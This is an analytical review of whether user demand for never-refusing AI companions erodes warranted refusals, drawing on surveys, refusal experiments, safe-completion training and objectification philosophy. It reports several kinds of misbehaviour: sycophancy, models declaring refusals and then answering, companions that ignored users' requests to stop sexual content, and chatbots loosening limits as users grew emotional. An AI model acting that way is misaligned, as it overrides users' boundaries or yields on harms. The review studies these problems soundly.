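# Whether demand for AI companions that never refuse weakens refusals in AI

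## What it means for a companion to refuse, and for refusals to erode

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship or romance, rather than for a single task. Some companies sell apps for this purpose. Replika gives each user one lasting friend or partner. Character.AI and Chai let people talk with a large selection of characters, many of them written by other users, and Meta offers AI characters inside its social apps. Other people form the same kind of bond with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a companion by how people use it, whatever its designer intended. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop, likewise calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

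AI companions sometimes refuse requests, and many users dislike it. The worry is that companies will respond by making models that refuse less often, even when they should refuse, and that the change will spread to widely used assistants.

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on the survey question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Ten percent used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University reported that 27% of US adult internet users have social interactions with chatbots, a category broad enough to include discussing a family quarrel with ChatGPT. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion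 apps* (2026) reports that 35% have ever tried a companion app and 8% use one frequently. So probably about 4% to 8% of American adults regularly use AI for companionship, and several times as many use it for personal matters in a looser sense.

Much companion use seems to happen on general assistants. Shimabukuro (2026) points out that 83% of Elon's companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI, though someone who befriends one bot may well use ChatGPT for other things. The specialist apps are still sizeable. Character.AI had roughly 21 million US accounts when it was auctioned in bankruptcy, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

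### Ways of saying no

Suppose a user asks his companion how to read his former girlfriend's messages without her knowledge. If the companion simply declines, that is a flat refusal. If it names suitable spyware but leaves out how to install it, that is partial compliance. If he had asked only how phone-monitoring apps work, the companion could explain in general terms what they record and how a phone's owner can detect one, but omit the steps for planting it. OpenAI calls this a safe completion. A safe completion can look much like partial compliance, but the information it gives the user is safe to share.

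Models sometimes declare a refusal and then supply the answer anyway, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies by what the user actually gets. The study gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of cases and partial compliance in 4%. It also coded whether models declined without giving a reason or cited a lack of ability, the provider's policy or, most often, the wrongness of the act. Lack of ability is especially relevant to companions because it includes the claim to have no body, feelings or personhood. A companion that refuses to say "I love you" on those grounds also tells the user what kind of relationship they have.

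Boundary-setting means telling the user about a limit on what the companion will do or be for them. It doesn't have to come with a refusal. For example, a companion can mention that it is no substitute for a therapist and then answer the question.

Pushback is disagreement with what the user says or plans. A companion that looks up the train to the former girlfriend's town, but adds that the trip is a bad idea, has pushed back without refusing. The usual failure to push back is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes answers less accurate or advice worse. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, calls sycophancy the hardest problem in companion AI. But a company could fix sycophancy while its companion stops refusing, or the other way round, so evidence about one is not enough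 to draw conclusions about the other.

### Safe completions

Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, complicate any count of refusals. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) begin with a weakness in the older method, which trained a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply in full or refuse. They asked o3, which was trained this way, for technical details on setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered in full when they worded the request as an engineering problem, but refused outright when they asked for the same details a little more bluntly.

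The newer method grades the reply instead of the request. One scorer rates the reply's safety, s, from 0 to 1. Another rates its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit for good alternatives and a well-explained refusal as well as for doing what the user asked. The training reward is the product:

r = h × s

To use invented numbers, a detailed dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A careful general overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours it over the other two. But the product is higher still, at 0.7, for a reply that breaks the rules mildly (s = 0.7) and satisfies the user completely (h = 1). Whether training favours such replies therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety scorer penalises small violations.

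To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe on the others, though it did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were mild. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged only replies to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

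The developer tested its own method, using requests about crime, sex, hate and private data rather than months of intimate conversation. The test is still decent evidence that flat refusals can become rarer without reducing safety. A safe completion declines part of the user's request, so searching for stock phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss it. Some later work is more conservative. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests are refused, but adds explanation and alternatives to the refusal.

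### Where a refusal comes from

A companion may refuse because of the model's training, the instructions it runs under, an external filter, or the company's written rules, which take effect through the other three. Some of these are much easier to change than others.

Training is the slowest to change. Developers show the model examples of good replies and then reward it for better ones, which spreads the tendency to decline across the model's numerical weights. To change that tendency, they need new examples or a new reward, computing time, and fresh tests, since training that changes one behaviour often shifts others. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its own rules, so refusals at this level can weaken without anyone deciding they should.

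An app's operator usually gives the model written instructions that set its role, including the character's description on a companion app. Users can add more, and the instructions take minutes to change. How far they can remove refusals depends on which instructions take priority. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public rulebook for model behaviour, ranks them in five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing typed into a chat can override the root rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm, and only OpenAI can change the system rules. App developers and users can override the defaults below that. Context alone can override a guideline, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate also permits swearing. A companion app built on such a model can therefore drop much of the model's reserve about tone, but by design it cannot drop the ban on helping with violence.

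An external filter is a separate program that blocks a user's message or a model's reply, regardless of how the model itself would have responded. An operator can tighten, loosen or remove the filter in a software update, without retraining the model, and can do so for just one group of users. Li and colleagues encountered such blocks in about 2% of cases, when they received an error instead of a reply. Because of filters, the same model can seem stricter in one app than in another.

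Written rules are easy to edit, although at OpenAI a broad set of teams has to approve the final text. An edit doesn't change the model until training reflects it, and OpenAI aims to write its Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. Written rules have the advantage that outsiders can read them and hold a model to them. Outsiders may have to look for changes themselves, since OpenAI no longer promises a blog post for every update.

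### Erosion, with numbers

A refusal is warranted when the request should be declined under the developer's stated rules, and false when the request is harmless. Erosion is a fall over time in the rate of warranted refusals, with the mix of requests held fixed.

In a hypothetical case, a companion receives 1,000 requests, of which it should decline 100 and answer 900. Three versions of the model handle them as follows.

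| Version | Warranted refusals (of 100) | False refusals (of 900) | All refusals (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 180 | 270 (27%) |
| B | 85 | 45 | 130 (13%) |
| C | 60 | 70 | 130 (13%) |

The last column shows that B and C each cut refusals by half, but not which kinds of requests they stopped refusing. B mostly corrected overcaution. It refuses 135 fewer harmless requests than A and lets through five more that it should have refused, while C lets through thirty more of these than A. B's loss is also erosion, strictly speaking, but if each version had been tested on its own random hundred requests that it should refuse, chance could easily explain a gap of five but not a gap of thirty.

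The overall refusal rate depends on the mix of requests, which shifts as users change. If only 50 of the next 1,000 requests deserve a refusal, an unchanged version A declines 45 of those and 190 of the harmless ones, so its overall rate drops from 27% to 23.5%.

The rules for what a model should refuse can also change. When OpenAI introduced safe completions, it also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy had the model refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions. The new one restricts replies that would make a harmful act materially easier, and it allows, for example, a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use. A model that gives this overview breaks the old policy but follows the new one. If each version of a model were judged by the rules of its time, a company could permit everything and record no erosion. A fair comparison therefore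 has to judge both versions by the same rules and treat any loosening of the rules as a separate finding.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that companion users weaken refusals across AI holds only if all five of its links hold: demand, signal, tuning, behaviour and spread.

For demand to weaken refusals, users must first want companions that never refuse, and want them enough to change what they use or pay for. If users complain but stay, or prefer a companion with something like a will of its own, their demand creates no pressure to weaken refusals. Sara Megan Kay told Axios that her Replika husband "isn't afraid to tell me no". She is one enthusiast and seems to mean disagreement more than refusal, so this is only weak evidence against the claim. Knox and colleagues raise a subtler difficulty with their example of a person who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Similarly,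 a user may resent a refusal tonight but, on reflection, want a companion that can refuse.

The dislike then has to reach the developer as a signal, such as a bad rating, a shorter session or a cancelled subscription. This route can be very direct. For example, the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement, meaning how much people use it. The dislike doesn't affect training if refused users leave no trace of it in the data, or if the company chooses not to train on such data. OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Only evidence about its training could show whether the company keeps this commitment.

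Next, the developer must act on the signal through training, instructions, filters or rules. A reward like r = h × s could stop the process at this point, since a reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however much users love it. The developer's change must also reduce warranted refusals. If the complaints are mostly about false refusals, the result may look like version B, and even a version C may do little harm behind a good filter.

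Finally, the weakening has to spread to general assistants. This could happen through competition, if the makers of assistants copy rivals that refuse less. It could also happen more directly, because many people already use ChatGPT as their companion, and their reactions could help train the model that everyone else uses. This step fails if companion chats are too small a share of the data to matter, and the companies behind the big assistants tell Axios that such use is rare. It also fails if a company trains its companion characters separately.

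Knox and colleagues propose similar causal links, from commercial incentives and engagement targets to harmful traits in companions, and say that nobody has yet tested these hypotheses. Any chain this long calls for caution. If each of five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. The links are probably not independent, since a company that trains on engagement may also be quicker to loosen its filters, and this would raise the figure somewhat.

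Refusals could also weaken because programmers, novelists and businesses dislike them. The Model Spec gives app developers wide latitude, and OpenAI justifies this partly by saying that those who impose overly restrictive rules "will be less competitive in an open market", an argument that isn't specific to companions. So a clear fall in warranted refusals among general assistants would not by itself show that companion users had caused it. Better evidence would be a fall that came after a developer began training on companion chats, or one that was steepest on the kinds of request companion users make.

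## What companion users want and how they react to being refused

Several experiments show how much people dislike it when a chatbot refuses them. It is less clear that companion users want a partner that never refuses, or that refusals drive them away. Most of the experiments used general assistants and participants with no attachment to the chatbot, so they are only indirect evidence of how someone would react if their companion of two years declined a request.

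### How people rate a refusal

In the most detailed of these experiments, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 American adults to put questions to a chatbot and rate its replies. The questions were innocently worded, but each came with a harmless or harmful motive for the participant to act out. One question, for example, asked for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. Some participants imagined they wanted to rescue a relative's family photos, and others imagined they wanted to expose someone else's private conversations. Each person rated four full answers and four refusals of different kinds.

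In a flat refusal, the chatbot simply declined. In an explained refusal, it also gave a reason, and in redirection, it declined and offered help with a safer topic. Partial compliance was a vague, general answer that didn't admit anything was missing. Satisfaction with full answers averaged about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. A flat refusal lowered it by 3.45 points, redirection by 2.74, an explained refusal by 2.68 and partial compliance by 1.41. Willingness to use the chatbot again followed much the same pattern.

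Participants minded a vague answer less than half as much as a flat refusal. Users who don't notice a refusal may not know to look for the answer elsewhere, but a developer who looked only at these ratings would conclude that the best refusal is one the user doesn't notice.

Giving a reason for a refusal seems to help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 factual questions with a chatbot's replies. Some replies were correct and some were deliberately false. Depending on the group, none, two or four were refusals, with or without a reason. On a five-point scale, giving a reason raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. It raised satisfaction with frequent refusals only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot had two stock reasons, too little information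 or conflicting information, so people who saw four refusals with reasons read each reason twice. The repetition may have annoyed them more than the number of refusals did.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though on average they could tell that the false answers were less accurate. Yet when Nahar and colleagues asked about the chatbot as a whole, including whether people would use it again, the groups that had received refusals rated it about as highly as the group that had not. Only people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the chatbot that never refused.

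These refusals were admissions of ignorance, which probably offend users less than a judgement on their request would. The result still suggests that someone can dislike a reply without turning against the product. That weakens the case that refusals drive customers away, but only somewhat, because the session lasted 17 minutes and users weren't offered a rival chatbot.

### Whether refused users leave

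On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Pasch examined about 50,000 of these votes in 2025. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Pasch found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. But unlike companion users, these voters can usually see another model's answer beside the refusal. Prompts that provoke refusals also differ from other prompts, and Pasch's comparison doesn't adjust for this.

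Kireyev studied what people do after a refusal. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation to compare similar users who happened to get different responses, somewhat as in an experiment. The comparison covered 15 models in two large collections of real conversations, and included only prompts that an automatic moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Users counted as staying if they sent a second message after the model's first reply.

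Kireyev had enough data to estimate the effect of a refusal precisely in 13 cases, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who stayed by about 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimated drop was 0.2 points, and the margin of error ruled out a drop of one point or more.

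Users who keep chatting after a refusal may still be unhappy with it. In one case refusals seemed to produce more messages, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request. The method also can't show whether people come back the next day. The models Kireyev names predate safe completions, so their refusals were probably blunter than those of current models. Users attached to a companion might tolerate more refusals because leaving means losing the companion, or they might take each one harder because it seems to come from a partner. A companion company could find out from its own logs, and Kireyev puts the cost at about 30 cents per thousand conversations.

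### Dislike of warranted refusals

The worry is that demand will weaken warranted refusals, so it matters whether users dislike these as much as mistaken ones. Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing this, because half of the requests in their study had a harmful motive. They conclude that people acting out a harmful motive react worse to a refusal than people acting out a harmless one, but their figures suggest that the harmless group reacts worse.

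The conclusion depends on a single term in a regression, a statistical model used to separate the effects of several factors. One factor was whether the chatbot treated the request as its motive deserved. The motive and the reply together fully determine this factor, so the regression cannot separate its effect from their combined effect. Adding all the terms together avoids the problem because it recovers the average satisfaction for each combination of motive and reply. The table gives the resulting loss of satisfaction compared with a full answer to requests with the same motive.

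| Reply | Points lost, harmless motive | Points lost, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 3.94 | 2.95 |
| Explained refusal | 3.16 | 2.21 |
| Redirection | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| Partial compliance | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Participants with a harmful motive minded refusals roughly three quarters as much as participants with a harmless one. A company that trained on such ratings would therefore have a reason to refuse both groups less often, and a somewhat stronger reason to do so for users with harmless motives.

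Even so, few of the refused questions broke a developer's rules. Participants asked, for example, how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and the harmful motive appeared only in their instructions. By the same calculation, participants given a harmful motive rated a flat refusal about 1.7 points less ethically appropriate than a full answer, which suggests that many of them thought the questions too innocent to refuse.

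The participants were also only pretending to want the answer. Someone who really wants to read his ex-girlfriend's messages may be much angrier at a refusal, or may have expected it and not mind. Kireyev's users made real requests, but the analysis doesn't separate those that deserved a refusal from those that only sounded risky. So there is strong evidence that people dislike refusals in general, but only weak evidence about warranted ones.

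### What people seek in a companion

Web traffic gives some idea of what people want without relying on surveys. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) collected traffic estimates for 110 platforms from January to March 2025. Romantic and sexual sites received 30% of visits to companion platforms worldwide and 44% in the UK. The UK figure seems to exclude general assistants such as ChatGPT. It corresponds to 5.2 million visits a month, which would be only about 6% to 11% of the total if companion-like use of those assistants were included.

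These explicit sites attract many people, but most don't visit often. The sites had about 29 million visitors a month worldwide, more than twice as many as mixed-use platforms such as Character.AI, which combine friendship, flirtation and support. But the average visitor came about 3 times a month, compared with 16 for the mixed-use platforms. Qian and colleagues suggest that the products are not yet good enough to satisfy the demand. It may also be that many visitors want occasional explicit material rather than a relationship. In that case, refusals of sexual requests would matter a great deal to the explicit sites and less to the platforms where people spend most of their time.

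Some users want fewer limits on sex, as shown by the protests after Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Qian and colleagues note that many explicit sites charge users to unlock sexual content, so some people will pay for it. But visiting a romantic site is weak evidence that someone wants a companion that would never refuse anything.

Surveys are a more direct source on motives. Fortune (2026) reported that 58% of boys found an AI relationship easier because they could "control the conversation", attributing the figure to the campaign group Male Allies UK. The group's report of its initial findings, *Boys and Bots* (2026), doesn't contain that figure. The report describes a January 2026 online survey of 1,018 boys aged 12 to 16. In it, 54% cited the lack of expectations or pressure as a reason for having an AI girlfriend or boyfriend, 50% valued deciding when to engage, and 49% said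 it was easier than dating.

These answers also suggest that control is part of the appeal. But only 20% of the boys knew anyone with an AI partner, so many were presumably explaining a relationship they had never seen. The report is also inconsistent about its 85% figure, giving it both as the share of boys who have talked to a chatbot and as the share who have talked to one or know someone who has. The survey is reasonable evidence that boys understand the appeal of a partner who makes no demands, but it can't show how many want one.

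Robb presents a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion and 33% used one for social interaction and relationships. These figures measure how many people might have such preferences, not the preferences themselves.

Interviews with adult users reveal more about what they value. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika for *Digital Companionship* (2026) and interviewed 30 of them. One woman, whose disability makes it hard to leave home, said her Replika is "probably not going to reject me". A divorced man stopped looking for human dates because his Replika gave him all he needed "without the hassle".

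Another woman asked her Replika whether it ought to advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted a week or two away from her. She was heartbroken and erased the conversation from its memory. These people seem to value safety from abandonment most. That is different from having every request granted, though being able to erase an unwelcome answer comes close to it.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun relationships with AI partners as young adults, and found more direct demand for compliance. One woman wanted less pushback and often turned to her companion because it would reliably take her side against her boyfriend. A man who wanted fewer refusals switched to the app Kindroid because it would make explicit images that Replika and Nomi would not.

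### Users who want limits

The woman who liked her companion's loyalty also complained that it made every topic sexual. When she objected, it told her that sexuality was part of its nature. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion to stop, and it apologised, then started again. A Replika user interviewed by Manoli and colleagues had nightmares for several days after a role-play turned to sexualised violence and she couldn't redirect it. Among the boys surveyed by Male Allies UK, one stopped using an AI because it suggested things that "didn't feel right".

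These users don't want a companion without limits, but most of them wanted it to respect the limits they set, which is a demand for obedience more than for refusal. A companion that always did as its user asked would have stopped when told to. Their complaints are therefore better evidence against companions that keep pushing for more intimacy than against companions that comply with everything.

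There is less evidence that users want a companion with a will of its own. Sara Megan Kay praised her Replika husband for telling her no, and a 71-year-old retired social scientist in Manoli and colleagues' study worried that an AI partner removes "the element of negotiation" from a relationship, and with it the chance to grow. He still uses Replika, and values it as a diary for self-reflection.

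Resistance from a companion can even increase a company's revenue. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants has an AI boyfriend that angrily blocks her when they argue. She uses up her daily free messages trying to win it back, and then has to pay for more. The conflict is staged and has little to do with declining harmful requests, but it shows that a company can keep its users without making a companion agreeable.

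Manoli and colleagues also found that many users form deep attachments but stop short of treating the chatbot as a full person, a pattern they call bounded personhood. One man described himself as married to his Replika but was "not ready" to believe that it really has thoughts and emotions. How this affects reactions to refusals is unclear. A user who doubts that the chatbot has a mind may think it has no right to refuse. The woman who feared rejection blames her Replikas' hurtful remarks on "programming they don't control", and she might likewise see a refusal as interference by the company. But nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allow, so they evidently want more than an endlessly accommodating partner.

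Demand for AI companions that never refuse probably exists only in a limited form. Many users want fewer refusals, and some will switch or pay to avoid particular ones, especially about sex. But the interviews and surveys give little reason to think that most companion users want a partner that never refuses.

### Blunt refusals and distressed users

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal can harm someone who is already in distress. They cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is roughly a million people a week at the 700 million users ChatGPT had in July 2025. Some of these people have nobody else to confide in. As they disclose more, they feel safer with the chatbot and may grow attached to it. Then a safety rule takes effect, and a script replaces the warm replies, gives a helpline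 number and ends the conversation.

The user may experience a refusal as rejection when they most need help, and feel too ashamed to seek help again. Ni and Yang compare it to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids as abandonment. They accept that a chatbot has not agreed on goals with its user and is not professionally accountable, but think users' emotional disclosure is similar enough for the comparison to hold.

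Their remedy keeps the refusal but changes how the chatbot delivers it. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis arises. If the conversation became dangerous, it would slow down and acknowledge the user's feelings, then explain in plain language which rule applies and that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault. It would offer two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, help with a message to a trusted person or a plan for calling a helpline. It would then agree on a next step with the user and leave them free to come back.

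The argument is plausible, but it rests on users' accounts and counselling theory. Ni and Yang present it as a viewpoint with a design to be tested, and offer no data on how often such harm occurs or whether their method prevents it. The experiments partly support it. Explained refusals did better than flat ones in Zheng and colleagues' study, but Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that even a well-phrased explanation may become less effective for someone who keeps triggering the same rule. The invitation to return also needs care, because it could easily resemble the constant coaxing that Chen and Hiniker's participants described.

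A chatbot that refuses more gently may also end up not refusing at all. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, tested popular chatbots on simulated users who grew more emotional and more determined to justify themselves. Some replies moralised rigidly, while others stayed sympathetic but weakened the limit, and these failures became more likely as the users grew more emotional. The simulated users were designed to be difficult, so real conversations probably go wrong less often. A company that adopts Ni and Yang's approach would still need to check that its companion withholds what it should late in an emotional conversation, not only at the start.

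## What objectification theory says about a partner that cannot refuse

Many users want fewer refusals from their AI companions. Some philosophers argue that a partner that cannot refuse is objectionable in itself, even if it never harms anyone. They draw on feminist work on objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. They write mostly about sex robots, because the debate began before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, but much of their argument applies to AI companions. It also suggests why people might want a partner who can't say no.

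### Ten ways to treat a person as a thing

Nussbaum's *Objectification* (1995) distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The philosopher Rae Langton added three more in 2009, listed last in the table. The right-hand column applies each of the ten to a companion that cannot refuse.

| Feature | Treating someone as | Does the companion fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for one's own purposes | Yes, it exists to satisfy its user |
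| Denial of autonomy | lacking a will of their own | Yes, it cannot decline |
| Inertness | unable to act | No, it talks and may start conversations |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with others | Partly: users can replace it, but many grow attached to one |
| Violability | having no boundaries to respect | Yes, since it cannot enforce any |
| Ownership | something to buy or sell | Partly: users pay for access, but the company keeps control |
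| Denial of subjectivity | having no feelings that matter | It varies, as many users care about its apparent feelings |
| Reduction to body | a body or its parts | Mainly in sexual products |
| Reduction to appearance | how they look | Partly, where users design its looks |
| Silencing | unable to speak | Partly: it talks freely, but its "no" changes nothing |

Nussbaum doesn't say how many features a case of objectification must have. She thinks people use the word loosely, sometimes for one feature and more often for several. One feature can also be present without another. Her word processor is a good tool because it isn't inert, and the same is true of an AI companion.

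Denial of autonomy matters most here. Nussbaum calls autonomy the "most exigent" notion on her list, because respecting it rules out most of the other features. If I treat you as someone who decides for yourself, I can hardly also treat you as my property, as a mere tool or as someone whose feelings don't count. I might still regard you as interchangeable with other independent people, and defenders of consensual sadomasochism would say I might even treat you as violable.

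Denying someone autonomy does not always mean treating them as a tool. Parents deny small children autonomy out of care, and people can love a pet that they own. So a companion that cannot refuse is not automatically a mere tool. With adults, though, Nussbaum thinks that treating someone as more than a tool probably does require recognising their autonomy. Her example is slavery, where an owner who treats a person as a tool can very easily stop asking what that person feels or wants. This claim is partly psychological, and she supports it with argument rather than data.

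Nussbaum also thinks context matters. She sees nothing wrong with using a lover's stomach as a pillow if he doesn't mind and is generally treated as more than a pillow in the relationship. A companion that cannot refuse has no wider relationship in which its wishes count unless the user chooses to provide one. Even the Replika user who was heartbroken when her companion wanted time apart could erase the conversation.

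Langton's idea of silencing also applies to refusals. In earlier work on pornography, she argued that a woman can be free to say "no" and still be unable to refuse, if her listener doesn't take the word as a refusal. An AI companion is in a similar position if it can write "no" but the user can generate another reply.

In psychology, "objectification theory" refers to Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts's 1997 proposal that girls and women in a culture that constantly inspects their bodies learn to see themselves as an observer would. They linked this habit to shame and anxiety, and through these to depression and eating disorders. Their theory is about what being objectified does to women, whereas the dispute over AI companions is mostly about what the user does or learns. It doesn't predict whether users will want a partner that refuses, but it could apply indirectly, for example if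 idealised AI girlfriends added to the pressure on real women to look a certain way.

### Robots that always consent

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, argues that designers have modelled sex with robots on prostitution, in which the buyer's viewpoint is "the only privileged perspective" (quoted in Hancock, 2020, *Should society accept sex robots?*). A robot with no will of its own would reproduce that one-sidedness, and Richardson expects its users to carry the attitude over to women.

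Hancock once worked with the campaign and shared this view, which fitted her research on street prostitution. She changed her mind after studying indoor sex workers, many of whom work like other self-employed people and campaign for their own rights. Her evidence is a good reason to doubt Richardson's picture of prostitution, but it does little to defend the robots. If sex workers can turn clients away, sex with a robot that can't is even more one-sided than the trade Richardson compares it to.

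The legal scholar Sinziana Gutiu makes a similar case without relying on prostitution. Her objection, as Danaher (2017) explains in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, is that a robot that always consents removes any need for communication, respect or compromise. She expects such robots to teach men that a woman consents unless she says otherwise, which would undermine legal reforms that require a clear yes. She also expects some users to withdraw from other people. Danaher points out that these predictions are somewhat in tension, since a man who avoids women has fewer chances to treat them badly.

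### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow (2017) argues in *Robots, rape, and representation* that if designers try to solve this problem by letting the robot refuse, they create another. He assumes that the robot feels nothing, so nobody can literally rape it. But if it looks like a woman, what its owner does with it can represent what someone might do to a woman.

If a robot can say no and its owner carries on while it protests and struggles, he is acting out a rape. Sparrow thinks that this may make real rape more likely, that it expresses contempt for women, and that enjoying it is a serious fault of character. He finds the claim about real rape convincing because advertising also works by pairing a product with pleasure. But he concedes that decades of research on pornography and violent games have not settled whether such effects exist, so he doesn't rest his case on them. A designer's innocent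 reasons for adding refusals don't remove the problem, because some buyers would predictably experiment with ignoring them.

If the robot always consents, nobody can use it to act out a refused advance, but it represents a woman who never refuses sex. The belief that women are always available is one of the ideas people use to excuse rape, so Sparrow thinks this design is disrespectful too. He concludes that there may be no ethical way to build a sex robot that looks like a woman. He suggests making the robot look like a machine instead, so that sex with it represents only sex with a machine.

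The dilemma is less severe for chatbots. A man can overpower a robot that refuses, but a chatbot can end a written scene by refusing to write its part, unless the app lets him edit the reply, generate a new one or start again. A company could also adopt Sparrow's solution and have the companion remind users that it has no body or feelings, though this would remove much of its appeal.

Sparrow's argument also covers only intimacy. A companion could decline every request for help with spyware and still accept every advance. So even if he is right, his argument gives developers no direct reason to keep the refusals that protect other people from harm.

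### Whether the symbolism matters

Danaher agrees that many sex robots will symbolise something objectionable, but he doesn't think this is enough to condemn them. Designers can change the symbol, for example by making a robot that sometimes refuses at random and gives a clear yes whenever it is willing. A society can also change what a symbol means. Among the Merina of Madagascar, husbands pay their wives for sex as a sign of respect, although some philosophers think such payment must corrupt a marriage. The Fore of Papua New Guinea honoured their dead by eating them, but this spread a brain disease, which gave them strong reasons to show respect in another way.

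On this view, whether sex robots are acceptable depends on their consequences, which could plausibly be good or bad. A man who is used to an ever-willing robot might lose patience with women who aren't. Or he might act out with the robot what he would otherwise have tried with a person. Danaher looked to research on pornography for guidance and found thousands of studies with conflicting results. He therefore proposed treating sex robots as a social experiment, with gradual release, monitoring of early users and a readiness to stop. He worried that by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is usually too widespread to control. AI companions have already reached millions of people, mostly without such precautions.

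Danaher's reply works well against anyone who wants to ban sex robots for their symbolism alone. It is less reassuring about the present, because an insulting symbol is still insulting today even if its meaning might change one day. His example of random refusal is also a poor remedy, because a user who is refused for no reason mostly learns to ask again later.

### Companion apps as a statement about women

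Holdier and Weirich argue in *AI Romance and Misogyny* that romantic companion apps objectify and subordinate real women by design, even if no user ever treats a woman worse as a result. They compare the apps to racist propaganda, which wrongs the people it caricatures whether or not anyone acts on it.

Holdier and Weirich argue that AI companion apps present a romantic partner as a replaceable tool that someone can own and that has no autonomy, which covers four of Nussbaum's seven features of objectification. They point to two features of the apps. The first, which they call relational invulnerability, is that the companion never loses interest, gets tired or leaves, and that a Replika user can set the status of the relationship with a click. The second is that the app exists to satisfy a customer, who can adjust the companion's personality, complain to the help centre or post a bad review.

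Holdier and Weirich use the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, in which people do things by speaking, to argue that companion apps subordinate women as well as present them badly. A referee who calls a player offside makes it so for the purposes of the game, and a parent who sets a bedtime changes what a child may do. They think companion apps do both kinds of thing, by ranking women with the background characters in a video game, who exist only to serve the player, and by giving users permission to treat partners that way. In this argument the speaker is the whole system, including its settings menu, so the chatbot doesn't need to understand or mean anything.

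The difficulty is that a companion app may have no more authority over the standing of women than a fan shouting "offside!" from the stands has over the game. Holdier and Weirich suggest that its authority could come from popularity, from the backing of large technology companies, or from users who accept its assumptions when they set a girlfriend's personality on a sliding scale. The Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had more than 660 million users by 2020, although not all of them wanted romance. Meta had no public association with romantic companions when Holdier and Weirich wrote, but its AI characters have since somewhat strengthened the point about corporate backing.

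Even so, a popular app may reflect men's views of women without having any authority over them. When a user goes along with an app's assumptions, this mainly changes the shared assumptions in that conversation. Part of Holdier and Weirich's own case is conditional, since they say the apps would license subordination if they gained enough authority over romance. They make a good case that many apps present a demeaning picture of a partner, but a weaker one that the apps thereby lower women's actual standing.

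### Refusals made to be overcome

If the problem is that companions can't refuse, companies could add refusals. Some already have, with poor results. The American company TrueCompanion promoted a sex robot, Roxxxy, with a choice of personalities. One, "Frigid Farrah", would probably "not be too appreciative" if its owner touched it in a private area. The New Statesman (2017) argued that such a setting makes rape seem normal and acceptable. The company replied that nobody should encourage rape and called the criticism "pure conjecture".

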